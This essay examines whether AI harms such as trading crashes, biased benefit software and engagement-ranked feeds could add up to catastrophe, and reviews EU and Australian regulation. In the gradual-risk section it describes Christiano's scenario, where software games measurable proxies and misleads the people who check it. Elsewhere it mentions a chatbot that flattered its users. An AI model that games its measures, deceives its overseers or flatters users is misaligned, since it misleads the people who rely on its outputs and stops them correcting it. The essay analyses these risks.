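A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide breakers after the 1987 crash, and they now halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent. The 2010 flash crash was too small to trigger the breakers then in force, so regulators added pauses for individual shares. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and it resumed in an orderly way each time. They respond only to price, so they would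 stop a fall caused by AI as readily as one caused by human panic.

But the prospect of a halt can make people sell sooner. Early in the afternoon of October 19, 1987, news broke that the SEC's chairman had mentioned a possible temporary halt, and traders reportedly sold more because they feared being unable to sell later. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that closed trading for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then abandoned it.

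Circuit breakers also work only where an exchange can halt all trading. Banks around the world trade currencies directly with one another, so no exchange could do this in October 2016, when the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar within minutes. The Chicago exchange paused trading in pound futures, but the Bank for International Settlements later suggested that this had made the fall worse, because some banks relied on the futures price and withdrew from the market when it disappeared.

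A trading halt gives people time to discover that a price is wrong, but it does not pay anyone's debts. On October 20, 1987, Chicago's exchanges suspended trading in stock-index products around midday, and shares in New York began to recover, but they fell again when the futures market reopened. A halt in share trading would not help thousands of lenders that had all used the same faulty model to decide who could repay a loan.

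### From falling prices to a broken economy

The flash crash temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). That is about a tenth of the $10 trillion in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 definition of a global catastrophe, but most of it returned within 20 minutes. A common estimate puts worldwide losses in the 1987 crash at $1.7 trillion, or about $3.2 trillion in 2008 dollars. Even that figure overstates the damage, because a fall in share prices does not destroy factories, and American investors who waited two years got their money back. Knight's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. The law would not have covered it anyway, because no frontier model was involved.

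Pricing software does its damage more slowly. At $3.8 billion a year, the estimated overcharge to American renters would take about 2,600 years to reach $10 trillion. If software raised every consumer price in the world by 1 percent, people would pay very roughly $600 billion more a year, and the total would pass $10 trillion in 17 years. But most of that money would go to the sellers, so it would be more a huge and unfair transfer than a loss to the world.

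If many firms built AI traders on the same leading general-purpose model and a fault in that model disrupted European markets, this could fit the EU AI Act's definition of a systemic risk.

The 2008 financial crisis is the closest finance has recently come to the academic threshold. By some estimates, it cost the United States alone more than $10 trillion in lost output. Rating agencies and banks had relied on similar models that badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the country at once, so a shared software error was part of the cause. Reckless lending and banks with too little capital also contributed, and nobody has a good way to divide the blame. If the models caused a fifth of the loss, which is only a guess, their share would be about $2 trillion.

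The 2008 crisis did much more harm than the crash of 1987 because it left banks unable to lend. Kyle and Obizhaeva likewise distinguish stock market crashes, which are usually short if governments respond well, from banking crises, which can take years to repair. Trading software would probably have to bankrupt banks faster than central banks could rescue them to cause a catastrophe. Even the 2008 crisis was far below the threshold of 10 million deaths. Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler linked it to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America.

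## Could many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

None of the harms described so far comes close to a global catastrophe by itself. But one country can have feeds full of angry posts, depressed teenagers, false benefit debts and fragile markets all at once, and each problem may leave it less able to deal with the others. Several researchers argue that an existential catastrophe could build up this way, slowly and without anyone intending it.

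### Weakened until something breaks

Most writing about AI and human extinction imagines a sudden takeover by a machine far more intelligent than people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a "decisive" risk. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" risk, for which her argument is roughly this:

1. Many separate AI systems do local damage to the economy, to politics and to security.
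2. The damage spreads between institutions, and each kind makes the others worse.
3. As it builds up, institutions become less able to repair it.
4. Past some threshold, a shock that they would once have survived sets off failures everywhere.
5. Therefore harms that are not existential one by one could together cause a collapse with no recovery.

She draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. Analysts trace a disturbance from its source, through the parts it spreads to, to the point where the whole system starts to behave differently. Some connections form loops. For example, a government might expand surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance.

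She illustrates this with a hypothetical "perfect storm" in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and trading programs have made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization may never recover.

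Much of this scenario involves misuse, including the cyberattack and the propaganda. Side effects contribute by weakening markets and public trust before the attack.

### Losing control without a crash

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a failure with no such breaking point in the first part of "What Failure Looks Like" (2019). It extends the problem of proxies to a whole civilization:

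1. Machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals that they can't.
2. Companies and governments will therefore give it proxies, such as profits or the number of complaints.
3. As the software improves, it will find ways to raise the proxies without serving the real goals, including by misleading people.
4. By the time the gap is obvious, people will depend on systems that they can neither understand nor replace.
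5. Therefore humanity could lose its influence over its own future while the measurements still look good.

A police force that wants fewer reported crimes, for instance, can prevent crimes or discourage people from reporting them. Today a journalist can expose the second tactic. Christiano fears that software will get better at hiding such tactics than people are at finding them. Speaking about handing so much over to machines, he said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "eventually, you're not going to be able to roll back those changes".

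*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm a society by who is responsible, and one category is harm for which no one in particular is responsible. In one of its stories, employers screen applicants with free software that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same software, which directs them towards the unemployed, and the arrests seem to confirm its predictions. The developers, the employers and the police each did something that seemed reasonable to them.

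Another of their stories, the "production web", ends in disaster for everyone:

1. Companies that automate their work and management can outcompete companies that rely on people.
2. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another, because it is faster.
3. People cannot agree on when or how far to slow this down.
4. Eventually the automated companies can supply all of one another's needs, so they have no commercial reason to protect human beings.
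5. Therefore they could exhaust the farmland, water and air that people need, although nobody set out to harm anyone.

Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to restrain.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the question of why institutions serve people at all. Their answer is that institutions need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that his guards might refuse an order. The argument, slightly condensed, is:

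1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labor and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. AI will also pursue any harmful incentives that already exist more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
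6. Therefore people could permanently lose the power to affect what happens to them, and perhaps even the means to feed themselves.

Oil states offer some evidence for the third premise. A government funded by oil revenue relies less on its citizens' taxes and tends to give citizens less say. Remedies can also backfire. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

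### How much AI each argument needs

All these arguments combine slow erosion, problems that make one another worse, and a loss of the ability to correct them. They differ greatly in the outcome they describe and the technology it would require.

| Argument | How it ends | AI it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | A shock causes collapse | Much of it exists, though the 2040 scenario adds more capable systems |
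| Christiano's slow failure | People lose their influence, perhaps in apparent prosperity | Software that outwits the people who check it |
| Critch and Russell's arrest predictor | One group is shut out of work | Present algorithms |
| Critch and Russell's production web | Companies exhaust what people need to live | Companies that run without people |
| Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment | People become powerless for good | AI that can do nearly all human work |

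People can easily confuse a collapse with a loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, as less severe disruptions that weaken a system until a critical event. But in the pathway it charts, people lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford necessities, which can happen without a critical event.

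A social media feed cannot run a company or replace a workforce. Kasirzadeh's argument is the only one ending in catastrophe that could apply to feeds, benefit software and trading programs roughly as they exist now, and it holds only if there is a tipping point.

### How a tipping point works

Imagine measuring the damage to a society on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is total collapse. Damage spreads by 20 percent a year, because bankrupt firms drag down their suppliers and distrust breeds more distrust. Meanwhile the society can repair 10 points a year. So:

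next year's damage = 1.2 × this year's damage − repairs

Suppose a pandemic or banking crisis does 30 points of damage. A year later the damage is 1.2 × 30 − 10 = 26 points, then about 21, and it is gone within six years. If the shock were larger than 50 points, the tipping point, the damage would spread by more than 10 points a year, faster than the society could repair it, and would keep growing.

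Now add some algorithms. None does any direct damage, but each permanently reduces the society's repairs by one point a year, perhaps by making it harder for people to agree on what to do. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Algorithms added | Repairs per year | Tipping point | After a 30-point shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | Recovery in 6 years |
| 1 | 9 | 45 | Recovery in 7 years |
| 2 | 8 | 40 | Recovery in 8 years |
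| 3 | 7 | 35 | Recovery in 11 years |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | Damage stays at 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | Collapse in 15 years |

The fifth algorithm is no worse than the first, but once it is in use, an ordinary shock destroys the society. Historians would probably blame the shock. A researcher who had studied any one of the algorithms in a year without a shock would have found no damage, so showing that each harm is small does not refute Kasirzadeh's argument.

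### What researchers would have to measure

To find out whether a real society behaves like this, researchers would need to know how quickly damage spreads, how quickly people repair it, and how much each algorithm slows the repairs. They would also need to know whether the effects of different algorithms add together.

Recovery times might give a warning. In the table, they lengthen from 6 years to 11 before the first shock with no recovery. "Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions" (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes the same slowing in models of ecosystems, the climate and other systems close to a tipping point. An ecologist can disturb a small lake several times and time each recovery, but countries suffer few large shocks, and a banking crisis and a pandemic are so different that comparing the recoveries would reveal little about algorithms.

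Existing experiments don't measure whether smaller harms add up to a catastrophe. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured how people felt about the two American parties, but nobody knows how much hostility between parties slows a government's response to an epidemic. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need ways to identify the thresholds, and hopes that computer simulations will support her hypothesis.

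Simulations of this kind have a mixed record. Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics* (1971) presented a computer model of the whole world, and its main run showed population falling during the twenty-first century. The economist William Nordhaus replied in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973) that Forrester had not tested the model's relationships against evidence, and that the decline would not appear under different assumptions. A simulation of accumulative risk would face the same criticism unless somebody first measured the links between the harms.

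In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggests learning from banking. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. This is more promising than simulating the world, because stress tests are meant to reveal weaknesses before a disaster. But the method would be harder to apply to public trust, because regulators have no record of it comparable to a bank's capital figures.

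Kulveit and colleagues propose their own measures, such as the share of national income that goes to AI systems and the share of big corporate decisions that AI makes. These would be easier to collect, but they would show only how far AI had replaced people, not how well a country could recover from a shock.

### Do the harms really add up?

Some effects of algorithms cancel out. Twitter seems to have reduced Donald Trump's vote in 2016 and 2020, while X's algorithm moved its users to the right in 2023. Other effects fade, like the better mood of people who saw fewer hostile posts. Reducing one harm can also increase another, as when a filter that hid toxic posts left people more anxious and depressed.

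The combined effect of many algorithms depends heavily on whether their side effects push in the same direction. If 100 algorithms each change a society's resilience by one point in the same direction, the total change is 100 points. If each is as likely to help as to harm, the total change will typically be about 10 points, and it may be an improvement.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same incentives operate everywhere. Companies in every industry want to cut costs and governments everywhere want to keep up with their rivals, so the effects of AI may well push society in the same direction. This argument is persuasive about replacing workers, but less so about feeds, benefit software and pricing programs, which have different owners and objectives.

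The links in the 2040 scenario are also mostly assumptions. Suppose getting from the blackout to permanent collapse takes five steps. If each step has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of permanent collapse is about 3 percent. Kasirzadeh would answer that a weakened society makes every step more likely. At 90 percent per step, the chance of collapse rises to 59 percent. Her scenario gives no way to choose between these figures.

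Real disasters provide a partial test. In July 2012, grid failures in India cut off power across a region with about 600 million people. Engineers restored most of it within about a day, and there was no financial crash or general breakdown of order. But a coordinated attack might keep the power off for weeks.

The COVID-19 pandemic, which Kasirzadeh herself cites, is a harder test. She answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly reach all the others, as the pandemic did. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, which makes it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard. Still, world economic output was back above its 2019 level by 2021, while billions of people were using social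 media. This recovery doesn't show that the world would recover again, but it suggests that the world was not close to a tipping point in 2020.

### Would people respond in time?

When harms build up over decades, people have time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He thinks they include only the feedback that makes things worse. English textile workers resisted by smashing machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, to absorb some shocks that might cause serious conflict in the United States, so he thinks it unlikely that every country will follow the same path.

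If damage in the tipping-point model alarms people enough that the society makes one extra point of repairs for every four points of damage, the extra repairs exceed the 20 percent spread and the tipping point disappears. Even with all five algorithms in place, the society then recovers from the 30-point shock in six years.

The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries but argues that the ability to self-correct shrinks over time. Resistance can also fail or do damage of its own. The English machine-breakers lost. Jedlička himself expects that conflict over AI could turn violent, and a civil war over automation would be a shock to society rather than a way of repairing it.

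Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might take away people's means of resistance. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers would not fire on a crowd. An automated police force would remove that check. This reply is serious if AI can do most human work, but present-day feeds cannot suppress a revolt, so it offers little support for worries about them.

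People also have to notice the problem first. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to work out an ideal diet for himself. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, and when he removed vinegar it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. He gave up and used common sense. People usually find the limits of a new tool this way, before it does much harm. Christiano's argument is about mistakes that look like success, such as software that wins its users' trust by deceiving them. OpenAI's flattering chatbot was more like Dantzig's diet, because the flattery was so obvious that users joked about it.

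Vredenburgh explains why a slow danger might not produce a useful warning. She was responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had set out the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, a technical barrier stops AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. She points out that this would not remove accumulative risk, because companies and governments could go on installing the AI they already had. In another, a terrible accident persuades the public to ban dangerous systems. But before 2008, banks ran down their reserves for years, and because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, no disaster prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile.

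She also doubts that governments could rely on the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. As an invented example, suppose a government refuses anything with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a collapse. It then considers 1,000 uses of AI, each with a 0.01 percent chance, and approves them all. If the risks are independent, the total chance of a collapse is about 9.5 percent. To avoid this, the government would have to judge the 1,000 uses together, which the principle does not require.

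### A prediction with no date

A forecast that society will eventually collapse is hard to refute, because the harms may still be building up if nothing happens this year, and any crisis can be read as the start of the collapse. Kasirzadeh sets her story in 2040 but does not offer that date as a prediction.

She does answer a related objection, that her model is too complicated to be useful, by saying that the world is complicated and that a realistic model would show governments what to monitor. That may be so, but her answer doesn't identify what evidence would count against the hypothesis. She also sees no inherent reason to find the hypothesis less plausible than a sudden takeover. This is a low standard, because nobody can test the takeover story until it happens either.

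The hypothesis would be easier to test if its supporters committed to specific predictions, which none has yet done. They could predict, for example, that regions where people rely most on engagement-ranked feeds will recover more slowly from similar floods or recessions than regions that are otherwise alike. If several such predictions failed, there would be good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

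### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Without measurements, researchers have turned to expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk.

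For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level was "catastrophic", which meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like the global collapse of democracy. They did this once on the assumption that current practices continue, and again on the assumption that governments and companies make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

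| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The order of the top five means very little, because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. "False information" is the most relevant to feeds and chatbots, since its definition covers systems that inadvertently spread falsehoods.

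These figures are alarming, but the threshold for "catastrophic" is fairly low. The financial threshold is a hundredth of Bostrom and Ćirković's, and the damage from Hurricane Katrina would have exceeded it. A 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe from false information is therefore far less serious than a 12.8 percent chance that it ends civilization.

The panel may also have been too pessimistic. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and each rated the severity only of risks in their own field, where people are likely to be most worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists tend to rate extreme events as more likely than proven forecasters do. The number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

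The study's main limitation for accumulative risk is that the experts rated each danger separately. If 18 risks each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the other six each have a 5 percent chance, and all are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 89 percent. If the 24 risks are the same few disasters under different names, that chance could be little more than 20 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this combined chance. They also did not ask whether one harm makes another worse. The study is therefore a useful guide to what specialists fear, but it is not evidence that the harms accumulate.

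### Is social media an existential risk?

The harms from feed algorithms would almost certainly not add up to a catastrophe by themselves. A feed cannot kill everyone, and no experiment has found effects nearly large enough to bring down a civilization. A permanent dystopia would require a company or government to control what people see indefinitely, which would be more a deliberate use of power than a side effect of ranking posts.

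Social media is more plausibly a risk factor for other disasters, and even a small effect of this kind could matter. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with most of it coming from AI and engineered pandemics. If social media raised that chance by 1 percent of its value, it would add about 1 in 600, more than the 1 in 1,000 that Ord gave for one caused by nuclear war. Ord's figures are personal judgments, though, and the 1 percent is a guess.

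Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In a pandemic, a feed may spread false claims about a vaccine, but it may also carry a doctor's warning around the world before any government acts. Feeds could make voters too angry to agree on rules for dangerous AI, or make them demand such rules sooner.

Platforms could help settle this. A company that planned to replace its ranking algorithm could introduce the new one in randomly chosen regions a year or two before the rest. Researchers could then compare how well the regions coped with any epidemics, floods or disputed elections in the meantime.

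## Do societies notice and repair the damage in time?

How much harm an algorithm does depends heavily on how long the harm lasts. In the simplest case:

total harm = harm per year × (years until somebody notices + years until somebody fixes it)

Leaded petrol shows how much harm can result when societies are slow to act on a warning. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. Doctors warned in 1925 that the fumes would slowly poison the public, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimated that ending its use worldwide would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. At that rate, a delay of just over eight years leads to 10 million unintended deaths, which is a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard.

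No algorithm is known to have killed nearly as many people as leaded petrol. But the formula applies only to harm that stays constant and stops once somebody fixes the cause. In the tipping-point model, damage that spreads faster than a society can repair it has no such limit. Much of the dispute over catastrophe is therefore about whether people will correct the harm in time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

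David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads. By the time the real problems were obvious, people had built their cities around cars.

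Since nobody can foresee every harm, Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to undo. Facebook can change a ranking weight in an afternoon, but the ways people have adapted to the old weight are much harder to undo. For example, users who switch off X's algorithm still follow the accounts it led them to, and a company's revenue may depend on how long its feed keeps people watching.

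Algorithms are also harder to observe than cars. Anyone can count road deaths, but most of the evidence about a feed is on the company's own servers. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg. TikTok had changed its feed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the changes from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A control group is a good way to test whether a protection works, but the public could not see the results.

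Delay makes harm harder to trace. If a teenager becomes depressed over three years of using an app, the company that runs it will have changed its algorithm many times, and it can argue that any fault was in a version it no longer uses.

### How long correction took

The table compares the main cases, starting with the fastest correction.

| Case | First clear warning | Main correction | Time between them |
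|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Prices fell sharply from 2:41 p.m. | The exchange paused trading at 2:45, and most prices recovered by about 3:00 | About 20 minutes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Automatic emails reached staff before the market opened | Knight stopped the faulty code that morning | About 2 hours |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Some testers had doubts before the release in April 2025 | OpenAI restored the previous version | Less than a week after release |
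| Michigan's fraud detector | Unclear, but the system started in October 2013 | The state ended accusations without human review in August 2015 | Less than 2 years after launch |
| Facebook's reward for angry reactions | A researcher reported on negative comments in November 2018 | Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero in about October 2020 | Almost 2 years |
| RealPage's rent software | Journalists published an investigation in October 2022 | RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 | 3 years |
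| Robodebt | Government lawyers objected in 2014 | The government conceded in court in November 2019 | 5 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Members of parliament received an email in June 2014 | The highest administrative court reversed itself in October 2019 | 5 years |
| Anti-Rohingya hatred on Facebook | Activists began warning Facebook in 2012 | Facebook removed the army's pages in August 2018 | 6 years |
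| Instagram and teenagers | Facebook's own research raised concerns in 2019 | Meta settled with American states in August 2026 | 7 years |
| Hospital algorithm | Researchers published their findings in 2019 | The manufacturer worked with them on a less biased version | Unclear, but the bias dates from 2013 or earlier |

The fastest corrections came where the damage was obvious and the people who could stop it had a strong reason to. Knight Capital, for example, was losing millions of dollars a minute. In the slowest cases, most of the victims were poor, foreign or young, and the organization responsible lost little by carrying on.

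In most of the slow cases, somebody inside the organization knew about the problem early, and most of the delay came between the warning and the correction. Australian officials had legal advice against Robodebt's method before the scheme began, and Facebook's staff heard warnings about Myanmar years before the massacres. Collingridge's dilemma therefore explains less of this delay than one might expect. Better information would not have been enough without someone able to force a change.

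The dates involve some judgment. Warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight, because organizations receive many that come to nothing. Some of the corrections were also incomplete. Facebook went on rewarding comments, Instagram's personalized feed is still the default for teenagers, and many Dutch families are still waiting for money. Most importantly, the table leaves out any harm that nobody has discovered, even if it is serious and has gone on for 20 years.

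### The EU's cases against feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to get harms noticed and fixed sooner. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to look for systemic risks in their own services, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for failing to do either.

These duties do not by themselves change what an algorithm maximizes, and a company can report the same risk every year without reducing it. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports.

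The European Commission's case against TikTok is the most important test so far. The Commission opened its investigation on February 19, 2024, according to IT-Online, and two years later it preliminarily found that the app's design was addictive. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools.

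The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scrolling, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender system. The first two would only limit exposure, because a feed with breaks can still show whichever videos hold people's attention longest. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, covering their personalized recommendations as well as features such as autoplay.

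On November 6, 2026, the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about how it ranks videos. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed supplies, and the Commission thinks this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on those that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials argued that hundreds of videos in a row about what somebody eats in a day can harm a vulnerable teenager, even if a single one may be harmless. They also said that TikTok's remedies failed. For example, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

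The European Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch, which would change the algorithm's objective. Officials believe no regulator had taken this kind of enforcement action before. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings also have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

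What users say they want may still be a poor guide to their well-being. A girl who wants to lose weight might ask for more dieting videos. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt Twitter feeds from the posts people said they most wanted to see, the feeds became less angry but more one-sided. Platforms would be sensible to test feeds like these on some users first and measure their mental health as well as their satisfaction.

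TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The company is entitled to see the evidence and reply. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them.

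The Commission had still not made a final decision on TikTok's feed more than two and a half years after the investigation began. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five preliminary findings against TikTok, none with far-reaching consequences, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. One of the five did lead TikTok to make binding commitments on advertising transparency in December 2025.

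The Commission has imposed fines in cases that were easier to prove. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. By July 2026 it had accepted X's proposed remedies (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). That month it also fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026). Neither fine concerned how a feed ranks posts.

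A private lawsuit produced a narrower result much sooner. The Act entitles users of the largest platforms to a feed that is not based on a profile of them. In October 2025 a Dutch court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to a personalized feed after they chose a different one. The ruling lets people avoid the personalized feed, but does not change that feed for anyone who keeps the default.

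### Letting researchers see the data

The Act also gives researchers a right to request public data from the platforms, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data too. This access could help people notice harm earlier, though it doesn't change an algorithm's objective or limit anyone's exposure.

Enforcement of researchers' access to platforms' public data is also slow. The Commission issued a preliminary finding on TikTok in October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. The Commission also fined X for obstacles that had kept researchers from public data.

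Access to data would help most with problems like the hospital algorithm's bias, which patients could not have discovered for themselves. It would have made less difference to Robodebt, because the people in charge already had the evidence they needed.

### Keeping children off social media

Australia chose a simpler remedy. Since December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The law limits children's exposure to the algorithms but doesn't change them, so a teenager who joins at 16 gets the same sort of feed as before the law.

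The first results are modest. The table gives figures from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

| Australians under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

After Australia banned children from social media, about a fifth of the accounts disappeared, but the number of children using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. The falls were statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Most children who had accounts before the ban kept them or made new ones.

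A separate study, led by the University of Newcastle in Australia, followed 408 adolescents. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban. Roughly one in six adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the ban did not cover. This difference is consistent with the ban having a small effect, though older teenagers are an imperfect comparison group for younger ones.

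Some parents feared that Australia's social media ban for under-16s would push children to other services. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. Children who watch videos without an account may get less personalized recommendations, which could be an improvement, but they may also lose the protections that platforms apply to teenagers' accounts.

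Australia's government has defended its social media ban by comparing it with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is reasonable, since a law can reduce drinking without stopping every teenager. Three months is also a short trial, and the government plans to double the maximum fine for platforms to A$99 million. The study's early figures measure social media use, not depression or sleep, so they cannot show whether the ban has made children healthier.

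Other governments have not waited for that evidence. Spain, France, China, Turkey and the United Kingdom have introduced similar restrictions or said they plan to, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would bar children under 13 from social media. 13- and 14-year-olds could use only limited accounts, set up through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day.

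The EU proposal is more ambitious than Australia's law because it would also bar platforms' algorithms from choosing what children see based solely on engagement. The largest platforms would have to show that their services are safe for children and submit plans for an independent audit before launching relevant features, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026).

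An audit before launch would catch some problems while they are still easy to fix. But auditors also face Collingridge's dilemma, because they can test only for harms they have thought of. OpenAI tested its flattering chatbot before releasing it, but none of the required tests measured flattery. The proposal's rules are not yet in force, because the European Parliament and the member states must still approve it.

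### Can institutions keep up?

Regulating one platform or age group at a time will not prepare a society for every harm that AI might cause. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and calls it the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

Kapoor and colleagues chart views about AI by how seriously each view takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously it takes the obstacles that slow AI's effects. Some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to overcome the obstacles. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend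 more on how fast people and organizations change.

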